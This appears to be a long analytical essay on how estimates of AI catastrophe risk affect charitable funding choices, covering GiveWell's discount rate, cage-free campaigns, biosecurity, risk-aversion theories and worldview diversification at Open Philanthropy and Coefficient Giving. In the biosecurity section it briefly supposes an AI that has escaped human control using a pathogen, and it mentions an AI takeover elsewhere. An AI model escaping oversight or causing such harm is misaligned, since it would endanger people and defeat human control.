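Joshi also objects that GiveWell applies catastrophe risk inconsistently. The 2020 note discounts a child's future earnings for catastrophe risk but doesn't discount the benefit of saving the child's life, although extinction would end both. By 2023, according to Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, GiveWell did discount health benefits, but only for temporal uncertainty. Applying the full 1.4% annual discount to a saved child's 60 years of life would remove about a third of their value,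 as much as a 39% chance of extinction in ten years would. That discount is far too large for catastrophe risk alone, and most of the other upheavals on GiveWell's list wouldn't kill the child.

Rethink Priorities, which GiveWell had commissioned to review the rate, recommended raising it to 4.3% because of a higher growth forecast and a corrected formula. Its researchers kept the 1.4 points unchanged, with low confidence, and noted that other organisations linked to effective altruism put existential risk at anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3% a year. They also pointed out that GiveWell uses η = 1.59 for the discount rate but η = 1 when it values extra income. Using 1 for both would remove the allowance for rising wealth and lower the recommended rate to 2.3%, a change more than twice as large as Joshi's addition for catastrophe.

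Outside evaluators reported on the review in January 2026. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) records agreement that GiveWell should not discount benefits merely because they come later, and disagreement about η and about health benefits. One of the main criticisms was that a 4% rate discounts future money more steeply than it appears to, because GiveWell applies it to percentage gains in consumption, and a fixed sum becomes a smaller percentage gain as people get richer. With 3% growth, the rate on a fixed sum is just over 7%. An anonymous evaluator, in *Evaluation 2 of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026), considered both 4.0% and 4.3% reasonable and the difference not worth arguing about, because the right rate probably varies by at least that much between regions. GiveWell does not appear to have changed the rate since.

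GiveWell told a forum user that a much higher discount rate, 10%, would lower the value of future earnings for all its top charities. Deworming would look worse, but the list of top charities probably wouldn't change, because GiveWell also counts the deaths they prevent.

### Animal welfare reforms

The same calculation works for a cage-free campaign. Suppose companies carry out a reform two years from now that improves hens' lives for 15 years. Human extinction in year ten would also end egg farming, so the last seven years of benefit would be lost. The campaign loses 0.5% of its value at a 1% risk, 4.7% at 10%, and 23% at 50%. These losses are a little over half of those for the child, because the benefits come sooner. An AI takeover that left people alive and farming might not reduce the benefit to hens at all.

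AI could also change farming without a catastrophe. If it made cultured meat and egg substitutes very cheap, the reform might have no effect in its later years. But AI could instead make factory farms more profitable and increase the number of hens. Suppose each outcome has a 30% chance of happening in year ten, and that the first would end egg farming while the second would double the number of hens the reform protects. The expected benefit would then stay the same because the two effects cancel out.

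Greater wealth reduces the number of people who need bednets, but it may harm animals, since people have usually eaten more meat as they grew richer. It could also pay for better conditions for animals if enough people demanded them, and campaigns that shape attitudes today might matter more if AI-run farms later locked those attitudes in. Hayley Clatterbuck of Rethink Priorities rejects a flat discount, such as 50%, on all work outside AI because AI might make a problem worse or raise the stakes of what people do about it now, and either would increase the value of current projects.

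### The 40% discount

In 2026 Rethink Priorities launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which divides donations among other charitable funds according to a model of their cost-effectiveness. The model initially applied a flat 40% discount to the estimates for everything except AI work, to account for both the risk of catastrophe and the chance that AI would make current programmes less useful.

In Rethink Priorities' discussion of the fund's launch, a commenter asked whether the figure was enough to justify giving 46% of the money to animal welfare. Marcus Davis, who runs the organisation, replied that he had informally asked several people who work on AI or on comparing causes, including some at AI companies, and combined their answers with his own judgement. He called the figure an approximation with no rigorous model behind it and hoped to replace it with a survey or a Delphi panel.

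For the child with 60 years ahead, a 40% loss would require a 48% chance of extinction in ten years. Few published estimates come close to that, so nearly all of the discount must come from programmes becoming less useful. A funder who lowered their estimate of catastrophe risk from 10% to 1% would have little reason to change the 40% discount.

Davis also reported results for a 90% discount, which left the other causes with 10% of their value instead of 60%. AI work still got little more money. Catastrophic risks as a whole got less, probably because the discount also applied to biosecurity and nuclear risk. He attributed the small effect on AI to the way the model combines attitudes to risk, diminishing returns and several worldviews.

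Some invented scores show how this can happen. Suppose cage-free campaigns score 50 before the discount, 30 after a 40% discount and 5 after a 90% discount. Under a worldview that excludes long shots, AI safety might score zero, so the campaigns rank higher at either discount. Under one that gives most weight to the far future, AI safety might score 1,000 and rank higher at either discount. The ranking changes only under worldviews where AI safety scores between 5 and 30, and if little of the budget is allocated under those worldviews, little money moves.

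The test is limited evidence about the effect of the risk level. It changed the value of the other causes and kept the estimate for AI safety fixed, whereas a tenfold change in the risk level mostly changes that estimate. Davis also didn't give the new percentages.

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* describes a later version of the model, in which users set a separate multiplier for each fund. The multiplier covers every effect of AI except extinction, which the model handles separately by cutting the fund's benefits short. A multiplier of 0.5 halves a fund's value and one of 1.5 raises it by half, so the model can now represent the gains that Clatterbuck had in mind.

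Separating extinction risk from AI's other possible effects shows how much the risk level matters. If the chance of extinction in ten years is 10%, saving a child keeps 91.7% of its value, and a multiplier of 0.65 for the other effects reduces that to about 60%, the same as the old discount. If the chance is 1%, the same multiplier leaves 64%. Lowering the risk estimate from 10% to 1% therefore changes the result by four or five points, while the guess about AI's other effects accounts for most of the discount.

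### Biosecurity

Unlike bednets and cage-free campaigns, biosecurity grants are meant to reduce a danger that AI can increase. An AI system might help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen, or a system that had escaped human control might use one itself. AI could also speed up outbreak detection and vaccine development, so its net effect on pandemic risk is uncertain.

A funder can easily double-count a pandemic that AI helped to cause, once as an AI catastrophe and once as a pandemic. Suppose the risk of AI catastrophe is 10%, the risk of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 3%, and both figures include the same one percentage point for pandemics that AI helped to cause. The total risk is then about 12%, but adding the two figures would give 13%. Adding unrelated risks also overstates the total, though by less, because a civilisation can only end once. If the 10% and 3%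 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 12.7%.

The overlap also makes biosecurity more valuable as the AI estimate rises. Suppose pandemics without AI carry a 2% risk, and a tenth of all AI risk runs through pathogens. Biosecurity then addresses a 3% risk if AI risk is 10%, but only 2.1% if AI risk is 1%. Preventing a pandemic is worth less if AI later destroys humanity in some other way, and the chance of that is 9% in the first case and 0.9% in the second. After allowing for this, a biosecurity grant that removes a fixed share of pandemic risk is worth about 31% more when AI risk is 10% than when it is 1%. If AI dangers recurred in every later century, Thorstad's correction to the biosecurity estimates would reduce or reverse this gain.

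Davis gave similar reasons for discounting biosecurity by less than 40%. An AI catastrophe could come about through pathogens, and measures such as wider access to protective equipment would help whether or not AI was involved. The commenter who had questioned the discount added that people who work on biosecurity could probably switch to new problems more easily than people who work on animal welfare.

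A funder dividing money among extinction risks also has to estimate how much of the total risk comes from each. Rethink Priorities warns that small changes in the shares of risk assigned to AI, pandemics and nuclear war can shift significant parts of its allocation. For example, suppose the total risk is 10%, and $1 billion removes either 1% of AI risk or 4% of pandemic risk. Spending the money on AI then reduces total risk more only if AI risk is more than four times as large as pandemic risk.

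| Share of total risk from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | Basis points removed by $1 billion for AI safety | Basis points removed by $1 billion for biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 8 | 6 |
| 70%, 25%, 5% | 7 | 10 |

Moving ten percentage points of the total risk from AI to pandemics lowers AI safety's value by an eighth but raises biosecurity's by two-thirds, because biosecurity started with the smaller share. In this example, that is enough to change which one the funder prefers. Published estimates of AI's share differ by more than ten points. AI accounts for 60% of Ord's total for existential risk. In the 2022 tournament, it accounts for half of the total risk of extinction by 2100 using the experts' medians and 38% using the superforecasters', though medians don't add up exactly.

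For bednets and cage-free campaigns, what matters is the total risk of extinction, not how much of it comes from AI, because extinction would cut off the same years of benefit whatever its cause.

Expressing risks as shares of a total can also mislead a funder who has learned something about only one risk. Suppose AI and all other dangers each carry a 5% risk, and new evidence raises the AI figure to 20%. AI's share rises from 50% to 80%. If the funder updates the shares but keeps the total at 10%, the risk from everything else falls from 5% to 2%, and biosecurity appears to lose 60% of its value although nothing about pandemics has changed. The funder should instead raise the total to about 25%, which leaves the pandemic estimate unchanged.

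## Aversion to risk, to making no difference and to doing harm

If AI safety spending saves healthy life-years at an average of $3 each, it looks far more cost-effective than bednets at $50, but that average is taken over possible futures, and in nearly all of them the money changes nothing. If the risk of extinction from AI is 10% and $1 billion removes a hundredth of that risk, a $1 million grant has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. If the risk is 1%, the chance is one in ten million.

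People often confuse the probability of an AI catastrophe with the probability that a grant makes a difference. A critic who calls AI safety a bet on a tiny chance means the second, while a defender who replies that 10% isn't tiny means the first, so both can be right. Raising the risk estimate tenfold makes the grant ten times as likely to make a difference, but the chance is still very small.

### Three kinds of aversion

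Many people don't choose the option with the highest expected value, for at least three different reasons.

Someone averse to the worst outcomes gives them more weight than their probability alone would. A homeowner does this by paying $1,500 a year to insure against a 1% chance of losing $100,000, although the average loss is only $1,000. Someone averse to making no difference cares about what their own money achieves, and might rather save ten lives for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 2,000. Someone averse to unknown probabilities (ambiguity aversion) avoids options whose odds are in dispute. Suppose specialists agree that one project would remove one basis point of risk, but half say a second project would remove four and half say it would add two. The average estimate is the same for both, but this funder chooses the first.

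Pettigrew sets out the philosopher Lara Buchak's formula for attitudes like these. It starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by R(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The result is the expected value if R(p) = p, and the chooser is risk-averse if R(p) = p². In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher named Sheila can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has an expected value of 50, but the squared function scores it at 0.5² × 100 = 25, so she chooses the first.

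The table applies the squared function to a $1 million grant from a funder who counts only people alive now. Bednets save 333 children, each of whom has 60 healthy years ahead unless extinction comes first.

| Attitude | AI safety, 10% risk | Bednets, 10% risk | AI safety, 1% risk | Bednets, 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aversion | 330,000 | 18,000 | 33,000 | 19,800 |
| Averse to the worst outcomes | 594,000 | 16,200 | 65,300 | 19,600 |
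| Averse to making no difference | 0.33 | 16,200 | 0.0033 | 19,600 |

Both averse funders square probabilities, but they square different ones. The funder who fears the worst outcomes squares humanity's chance of survival. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the safety grant raises that chance from 90% to 90.0001%, and squaring both figures makes the gain count 1.8 times as much. The funder who fears making no difference squares the chance that the grant changes the outcome, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a trillion. For this funder, a tenfold rise in the risk makes the safety grant a hundred times as valuable, but the grant is still about 50,000 times worse than bednets.

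Aversion to the worst outcomes doesn't always favour safety work. With this function, the grant counts for 2(1 − P) times its expected value, where P is the risk level. At a 90% risk, it counts for only a fifth of its expected value, because a cautious person who thinks catastrophe is very likely already treats it as nearly certain.

### Following expected value to tiny chances

Pettigrew compares the expected value of two donations. One has a 90% chance of saving ten children, who would each live another 70 years, so its expected value is 630 life-years. The other lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million billion. If the future holds more than 9 billion billion life-years, the second donation has an expected value of more than 9,000 life-years, far higher than the first, even though it will almost certainly achieve nothing.

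A small donor who maximises expected value would give everything to the cause they rate highest. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) describes Mustafa, who is choosing between two health charities and gives each a 50% chance of doing no good. Splitting his $1,000 would lower the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. But he would maximise expected value by giving it all to the charity he rates slightly higher, because $1,000 is too little for diminishing returns to matter.

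Critics object that a large enough payoff can then make up for any probability, however small, and that nobody can estimate such small probabilities. If Pettigrew's probability of one in a million billion were a hundred times too high, the second donation would be worth 90 life-years, less than the first.

For AI safety, the first reply is that the argument doesn't depend on chances this small or a future this large. On the assumptions above, a $1 billion programme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing extinction and is worth funding for the sake of people alive now. People wear seat belts even though the risk on any one journey is much smaller.

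Greaves and colleagues go deeper and argue that a funder who wants to be sure of making a difference can prefer worse prospects for the world. Suppose a coin toss decides how good the world will be, with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails. Grant A adds 10 either way, so the world ends up at 20 or 10. Grant B adds nothing on heads and 25 on tails, so the world ends up at 10 or 25. B offers the better prospects, since both grants give an even chance of 10 and B's other outcome is 25 rather than 20. But A is certain to make a difference, and a funder with enough aversion to making no difference would choose it.

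The attitude can also be self-defeating when several funders share it. In another of their examples, two donors each choose between saving two lives for certain while causing a small harm, and an even chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two gambles will succeed. Each donor avoids the gamble, so together they save four lives and cause two small harms. If both had gambled, they would have saved four lives and caused no harm.

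These examples count strongly against a funder who claims to care only about the state of the world. They don't show that such a funder must choose AI safety, because the donors' gambles cancel out perfectly, whereas a thousand safety grants of $1 million would together still have a 99.9% chance of preventing nothing. Greaves and colleagues also don't call the attitude immoral, since people may have reasons other than benevolence for wanting to make a difference. They add that the chance of extinction isn't tiny, so a rule of ignoring tiny probabilities excludes safety work only if the funder applies it to the grant's own chance of making a difference.

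### Projects that might backfire

A safety project can also make things worse, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. In a 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, Duffy scored twelve hypothetical projects under several kinds of aversion. Seven of them have a 45% chance of raising the risk if they have any effect. If such a project has a 90% chance of having an effect, it has a 49.5% chance of lowering the risk and a 40.5% chance of raising it.

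The table shows some of the scores, in healthy life-years per $1,000, adjusted for each attitude. Duffy reports the adjusted scores as powers of ten, so they are approximate here.

| Option | Chance that any effect is harmful | No aversion | Slight aversion to no difference or harm | Stronger ambiguity aversion | Moderate aversion to the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project removing 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 10% | 188 | 30 | 130 | 25 |
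| Project removing 1.5 basis points | 45% | 200 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Project removing 7.2 basis points | 10% | 844 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Project removing 6.9 basis points | 45% | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Cage-free campaigns, higher welfare weights | Small | 1,132 | 630 | 630 | 1,300 |
| Bednets | Small | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

The first two projects are almost equally good on average, but slight aversion to making no difference or doing harm makes the second worse than doing nothing. The same happens to all seven projects with a 45% chance of backfiring. One of them removes 55 basis points per $1 billion on average and scores 6,320 with no aversion but about −3,000 with slight aversion. The table shows the milder of Duffy's two models of this aversion. In the other, even the project that removes 7.2 basis points, which has only a 10% chance of backfiring, scores about −16.

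A simpler rule, under which a funder counts each unit of harm as several units of benefit, shows why the 45% matters so much. If a backfire does a third as much harm as a success does good, a project with a 45% chance of backfiring is worse than nothing when harm counts more than 3.7 times as much as benefit. With a 10% chance, the threshold is 27 times. If a project raises or lowers the risk by a fixed share, the level of risk doesn't change either threshold, because a tenfold higher estimate makes both successes and backfires ten times as large.

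Duffy's ambiguity-averse funder is easier to satisfy because this funder values any cut in the probability of catastrophe, whether or not a catastrophe would have happened. At the stronger level of ambiguity aversion, only four projects become worse than doing nothing. Each has just a 20% chance of any effect and, if it has one, a 45% chance that the effect is harmful. Duffy also allows their harmful effects to be larger.

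Duffy writes that aversion to the worst outcomes makes existential risk work look better relative to other causes. That is true compared with the results for funders who fear making no difference, since all twelve projects score above zero, but the scores are lower than with no aversion. The project that removes 1.6 basis points falls from ten times as good as bednets to barely better than them. Duffy counts widespread animal suffering among the worst outcomes, which helps explain why cage-free campaigns keep their value.

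These conclusions depend on assumed probabilities that a grant will backfire, which nobody has measured. A cautious funder would learn more from studying how a particular grant might go wrong than from a better estimate of AI risk.

### Disregarding the best outcomes

A funder might instead distrust the most optimistic simulations. Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* shows the effect in the 2026 model behind its Cross-Cause Fund, using the example of a donor who gives weight to the far future and none to animals. An "upside sceptical" setting counts outcomes fully up to the 97.5th percentile, then reduces their weight to 1% at the 99th percentile and zero by the 99.9th.

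| Fund | No aversion | Upside sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear risk | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

This one change turns the AI fund's score from hugely positive to hugely negative, but lowers GiveWell's by only about 1%. A donor with $10 million moves all of it from biosecurity to GiveWell.

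The AI fund's original score is positive, but its sceptical score is negative and 25 times as large in magnitude. The original score is a small difference between two much larger sums, about +2.8 × 10³¹ from the outcomes that the sceptical score discards and about −2.7 × 10³¹ from the rest. If the harmful outcomes were just 5% worse, the original score would also be negative.

If a tenfold change in the risk estimate scaled good and bad outcomes equally, the AI fund would still beat GiveWell by a factor of more than 10²⁴ without scepticism, and its score would still be negative with scepticism.

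The setting discards the best outcomes and keeps the worst. A rule that discarded both might give a very different score. Rethink Priorities calls the cut-off a judgement call and says another threshold would have produced different results. The number of simulations also matters. A commenter on the group's 2023 model pointed out that it ran 150,000 simulations by default but needed billions to show the dominance of existential risk work, whose value comes from very rare outcomes.

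### When survival itself is the gamble

Aversion to the worst outcomes favours preventing extinction only if extinction is the worst outcome. Pettigrew thinks a long, miserable future would be worse.

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | One in a million |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹³ | Nearly all the rest |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁶ | One in a thousand |
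| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | One in a billion |

In Pettigrew's example, a donation to secure humanity's future adds three in 10 billion to the chance of the happy future and one in 10 billion to the chance of the miserable one, so its expected value is positive. Pettigrew then applies R(p) = p^1.5, which is less risk-averse than the squared function. Because the happy future is the best outcome and very unlikely, its extra probability now counts for about 0.0015 times its size, while the extra probability of the miserable future counts for 1.5 times its size. The loss is then over 300 times the gain, so the donation is worse than doing nothing, and a donation that made a painless extinction slightly more likely would be better than doing nothing.

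The result depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure. If the rest of the example stays roughly the same, the gain outweighs the loss once the probability of the happy future exceeds one in nine, or one in three with the squared function. A funder who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% can easily give the happy future a probability that high, but one who puts the risk at 95% cannot. For this kind of cautious funder, a very high estimate can therefore count against work that only prevents extinction.

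Pettigrew goes further and argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose cautiously when others could be harmed. His example is the leader of a roped group of climbers, three of whose seven companions would rather turn back than risk a fall. He thinks the leader should turn back, and that donors should likewise give extra weight to the more cautious people their choice affects, including future people.

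Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, explain the climbing case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent, which doesn't require adopting those people's attitude to risk. They also note that present choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people will be, so a donor may have no fixed set of attitudes to follow. Mogensen, in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, adds that no known rule for combining people's interests gives acceptable results when population size can vary.

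Their most practical objection is that a funder who fears a miserable future can work against it directly, for example by trying to prevent permanent totalitarianism. If two efforts cut the chance of misery equally, one that makes good futures more likely is better than one that makes extinction more likely, whatever the funder's attitude to risk. Attempts to hasten extinction would probably involve war or dangerous technology, which could make a miserable future more likely.

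Pettigrew considers replies of his own, such as giving extra value to art and knowledge in the happy future, but finds them rather ad hoc. In the published version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, he remains agnostic about what to conclude. By Pettigrew's account, Buchak argues from the same theory that donors should put averting extinction ahead of improving people's health today, but health today ahead of making a long future wonderful.

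## Budgets divided among worldviews

Whether AI safety is a better use of money than bednets or cage-free campaigns depends on whose losses a funder counts, how long the danger will last, and how willing the funder is to risk achieving nothing. A funder unsure about these questions could average over the possible answers and fund whichever cause comes out best. Coefficient Giving instead reserves money for each of several answers, as it has since it was the Open Philanthropy Project. Under this policy, a tenfold change in the estimated risk of AI catastrophe can leave the global health budget unchanged.

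### Separate standards for separate budgets

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky explains the policy of the organisation he co-founded. He defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favour a certain kind of giving. These can include beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty. Worldview diversification means putting significant, though not necessarily equal, resources behind each worldview that the funder finds highly plausible.

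His main example compares hens with people. At the time, bednets cost about $100 for each year of life saved, and campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages for each dollar. If each hen gains two years that are 25% better, the campaigns provide the equivalent of a year of hen life for about one cent. Someone who values a hen's year as much as a person's should therefore think the campaigns are 10,000 times as good as bednets. The ratio falls to 100 for someone who values a hen's year at a hundredth of a person's, and to zero for someone who thinks hens don't suffer in any way that matters, and better data on hen housing would not settle their disagreement.

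In an early 2018 update, Open Philanthropy proposed dividing its capital into "buckets", each with its own standard for grants and its own test for whether to spend now or save. In the long-termist buckets, the foundation would judge grants by how much they improve the odds of a good long-run future. In the others, it would judge them by nearer-term benefits, counting only humans in some buckets and also animals in others. It expected to put at least half its capital into the long-termist buckets and about 10% into "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations.

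Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, an explainer from late 2025, lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. The organisation generally sets shares by how credible it finds each worldview overall, though it says it has no precise formula for balancing them. It accepts that this approach won't maximise impact by any single standard. It thinks smaller donors can reasonably stick to one area.

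Dividing a budget among worldviews is different from spreading money across causes to avoid diminishing returns. A funder who cares only about the long-run future, and thinks AI is the biggest danger to it, will still fund biosecurity after making the best AI grants. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, gave this reason for working on both in a 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. But she didn't think diminishing returns would ever lead such a funder to bednets, because on that view the future is perhaps 10 to 30 orders of magnitude larger than the present. Even a very speculative attempt to help the future, or saving the money, would look better. The foundation funds bednets only because it has set aside money for other worldviews.

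Within the long-termist bucket, lowering the estimated risk of AI catastrophe from 10% to 1% can put biosecurity ahead of AI safety.

A change in the estimated risk does not automatically move money between buckets. Suppose a foundation with $1 billion gives $500 million to its long-termist bucket, $300 million to health and $200 million to animals. If it lowers its estimate of AI catastrophe risk from 10% to 1%, the long-termist staff may move money towards biosecurity, but the health staff still have $300 million.

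### How the estimate can still move money between buckets

Open Philanthropy's 2018 update suggested treating the worldviews as people who could make deals. Long-termists and near-termists might agree to give the long-termist buckets extra money if the risk of permanent civilisational collapse in the next 100 years seems above X%, and the near-termist buckets extra money if it seems below Y%. The update gave no values for X and Y.

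Both sides can gain from such a deal because safety money removes more risk when the risk is higher. Suppose a safety bucket and a health bucket would each get $500 million, the AI risk is equally likely to turn out to be 10% or 1%, and $1 billion removes 1% of whatever risk there is. The table compares equal shares with a deal that gives safety $800 million if the risk is 10% and $100 million if it is 1%.

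| | Risk turns out to be 10% | Risk turns out to be 1% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk removed, equal shares | 5 basis points | 0.5 basis points | 2.75 basis points |
| Risk removed, with the deal | 8 basis points | 0.1 basis points | 4.05 basis points |
| Health money, equal shares | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Health money, with the deal | $200 million | $900 million | $550 million |

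On average, the deal removes nearly 50% more risk and gives the health bucket 10% more money. But because the health budget now varies between $200 million and $900 million, health benefits only if its returns diminish slowly. If they diminish quickly, the two sides would have to agree on a smaller variation.

Nobody made this deal before learning about AI, so the foundation has to imagine what the parties would have agreed to while they were still ignorant. Open Philanthropy called this imagined deal a fairness agreement. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that if the biggest known threat were an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of killing everyone, it would feel unfair for long-termists to keep a third of the money. She found it much harder to say what the parties should have expected. She preferred to start from what staff believed around 2010, when they began this work. If the bargaining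 started at the beginning of the universe, long-termists would trade away almost all their influence in smaller universes for control of the largest possible one.

Cotra suggested putting perhaps a quarter of the money under agreements of this kind. If a quarter were, a change in the estimated AI risk could move at most 25 percentage points of the budget through them.

A deal tied to the level of risk alone could also send money to a hopeless problem. If the risk is 90% because nothing can reduce it, the long-termists would get extra money and achieve little with it. Cotra's version partly avoids this, because it gives long-termists more if AI risk proves either larger or more tractable than expected. A deal tied to how much the next $1 billion would reduce the risk would avoid it altogether, but the parties would have to agree on a number that is even harder to estimate than the risk itself.

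Money can also move between worldviews to fund a single outstanding grant. In Open Philanthropy's example, cage-free reforms do 2,500 times as much good per dollar as GiveWell's top charities if a hen's expected moral weight is 0.5% of a human's. Staff then find a treatment for a rare disease that does about 1,000 times as much good per dollar as those charities. A funder using one scale would reject the treatment, since cage-free reforms do more than twice as much good per dollar. The foundation thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway, because it would do an unusual amount of good by human-centred standards while hens would lose only a modest amount.

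It is unclear whether a higher estimate of AI risk creates opportunities of this kind. If a grant removes a fixed share of the risk, raising the estimate from 1% to 10% makes every safety grant ten times as good, so the grants stand out only against what the foundation used to expect, not against each other. The answer then depends again on when expectations should be fixed. Open Philanthropy was willing to count AI this way. In 2018 it argued that, if its views on transformative AI were right, the present was something of an outlier in its opportunities to improve the long-run future, and it gave this as one reason for the large long-termist share.

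The most direct route is for AI safety to outperform other causes by near-termist standards. Open Philanthropy called it a "distinct possibility" that preventing some catastrophes would be justified by the benefits to people alive now. According to a comment on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, reducing existential risk would save present lives at a lower cost than GiveWell's top charities if each percentage point removed cost less than $234 billion, which is equivalent to removing more than 0.43 basis points per $1 billion.

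Lifland assumes a 10% risk and estimates that $1 billion of AI safety work removes 3.3 basis points of it. At that rate, safety work easily beats bednets. At a 1% risk, the same $1 billion removes 0.33 basis points, and safety work narrowly loses. If returns fall as steeply as the commenter expects, it loses at 10% too. A near-termist therefore needs a high risk estimate and fairly slow diminishing returns to prefer AI safety to bednets.

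If safety work did pass the health bucket's bar, the bucket's staff should start funding it, and the AI risk estimate would affect a budget it had never affected. A foundation can prevent this by how it defines its worldviews. A bucket that exists to help people alive now has to consider AI safety, but Coefficient Giving's global health worldview also generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, so a safety grant can offer excellent value to people alive now and still not belong there.

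The estimate may also affect how credible a worldview seems. Someone who came to think AI risk negligible would presumably have less confidence in a worldview built around preventing catastrophes. But confidence can't rise in proportion to the estimate, since a tenfold increase would turn 50% confidence into 500%. Cotra said the likely arrival date of transformative AI was roughly the most urgent factual question on Open Philanthropy's list in 2018 and 2019, when it was deciding which worldviews should receive most of its planned growth.

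### Testing the case for dividing the money

Coefficient Giving thinks the most compelling argument for dividing a budget among worldviews is that some moral outlooks have no common unit of value. Open Philanthropy's update uses hens to illustrate the problem. A funder might give even odds to two views, one on which a person matters as much as 100 hens and another on which a person matters as much as a billion. If the funder fixes the value of a person and averages the value of a hen, one person is worth about 200 hens. If the funder fixes the value of a hen and averages the value of a person, one person is worth about 500 million hens. The odds and the views give no reason to prefer either calculation.

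This is a good reason not to trust a single ranking of hens and people, but a weaker reason to keep separate budgets for AI safety and bednets, because both can save the lives of people alive now. Much of the disagreement about AI is over the size of the risk and what money can do about it, which are factual questions even though nobody can answer them well. Different values can justify a separate long-termist bucket, but not leaving the AI estimate out of the health bucket.

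Open Philanthropy was also cautious because near-termists often distrust speculative calculations, and using one to settle the disagreement would assume that they are wrong. This concern applies to AI, since a near-termist can doubt both the 10% risk estimate and the share of that risk a grant removes. But such doubt should lower the estimate or widen its range. It doesn't justify ignoring a change in the estimate that the near-termist accepts.

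Splitting the money also requires judgements, starting with how many worldviews to count. The 2018 update began with four, combining two views of animals with two views of the future. It then treated the two long-termist combinations as almost the same because they supported similar grants. With equal shares, long-termists would get half the money if there were four worldviews and a third if there were three. Open Philanthropy didn't plan to use equal shares, but weighting by credence doesn't remove the problem if people's credences depend on how the worldviews are grouped.

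The argument from diminishing returns works even if the values of different worldviews can be compared on a common scale. Karnofsky guessed that in causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare, giving ten times as much would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best one and 1 unit under each of the others. Giving the whole budget to the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while giving each an equal share achieves 5 + 9 = 14. Equal shares do more good until the best worldview is nine times as good as each of the others.

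For a funder who counts only people alive now, whether safety work falls above or below that line depends on the estimate of AI risk. Using the earlier costs per life-year, at a 10% risk safety work is about 17 times as cost-effective as saving children, and at 1% it is less than twice as cost-effective. The line is only a rough guide, because an unequal split would do better than both of Karnofsky's options. For a long-termist, the ratio is in the thousands or far higher, and diminishing returns don't come close to justifying spending on bednets. Karnofsky accepts that a gap of several orders of magnitude probably defeats the argument.

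Option value is the benefit of being able to change course. A foundation that already employs people in several fields can expand quickly if its views change, and Coefficient Giving says its views have changed significantly over the past decade. Funders can also learn from early results. Alexander Berger, who led Coefficient Giving's global health and wellbeing side, said in 80,000 Hours' *Alexander Berger on improving global health and wellbeing* (2021) that resources for cage-free campaigns grew more than tenfold because funders could see the early campaigns succeeding.

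Option value supports keeping a presence in each field, which may be cheap. Open Philanthropy thought around $20 million a year could make it a major player in some policy causes. But option value can't justify giving a field $300 million instead of $30 million.

The timing of the foundation's expansion matters more for AI. Cotra expected the best opportunities to come roughly five to ten years before transformative AI, because earlier than that researchers know too little about what they are dealing with, and later other funders may crowd in. A sceptical funder who expects to learn more has a reason to hire AI staff now. If it waits, it might raise its estimate of the risk too late to act on it.

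Karnofsky bases an argument from fairness on what people with different values would agree to before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money should spend some of it on the others' causes, up to the point of diminishing returns. By his rough numbers, the rich person gives up at most half of what they could have achieved for their own cause, while the others gain far more.

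The argument depends on which worldviews are included in the agreement. Open Philanthropy left out the view that charity should begin at home, although a great many people hold it. Cotra explained that the foundation includes only worldviews whose holders try to be impartial and to care about scale. That rule is reasonable for a foundation that wants to help others as much as possible, but it means the foundation has already used its own values to decide a good deal before the fair bargaining starts.

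The 10% for straightforward charity has a different justification. Karnofsky and the rest of the board felt uneasy about giving only a trivial amount to known ways of helping the poor while betting on causes such as AI. He thought a costly commitment would help people trust the foundation's motives, and other board members worried about deceiving themselves. Because the 10% is a minimum, no estimate of AI risk would lower it.

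### Missed trades

Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed budgets make a funder's choices inconsistent. Each year's grants imply an exchange rate between one kind of good and another. If the opportunities change and the budgets don't, the rate changes, and the funder could have done better in both areas by moving money between them.

Suppose the last $10 million in the safety bucket removes 0.1 basis points of risk this year and 0.2 next year, because more good researchers will be available. The last $10 million in the health bucket saves 3,000 lives this year and 2,000 next year. If the foundation keeps each bucket's budget constant, it implicitly values a basis point at 30,000 lives this year and 10,000 next year. If it instead moves $10 million from safety to health this year and $10 million from health to safety next year, it removes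 an extra 0.1 basis points and saves an extra 1,000 lives over the two years.

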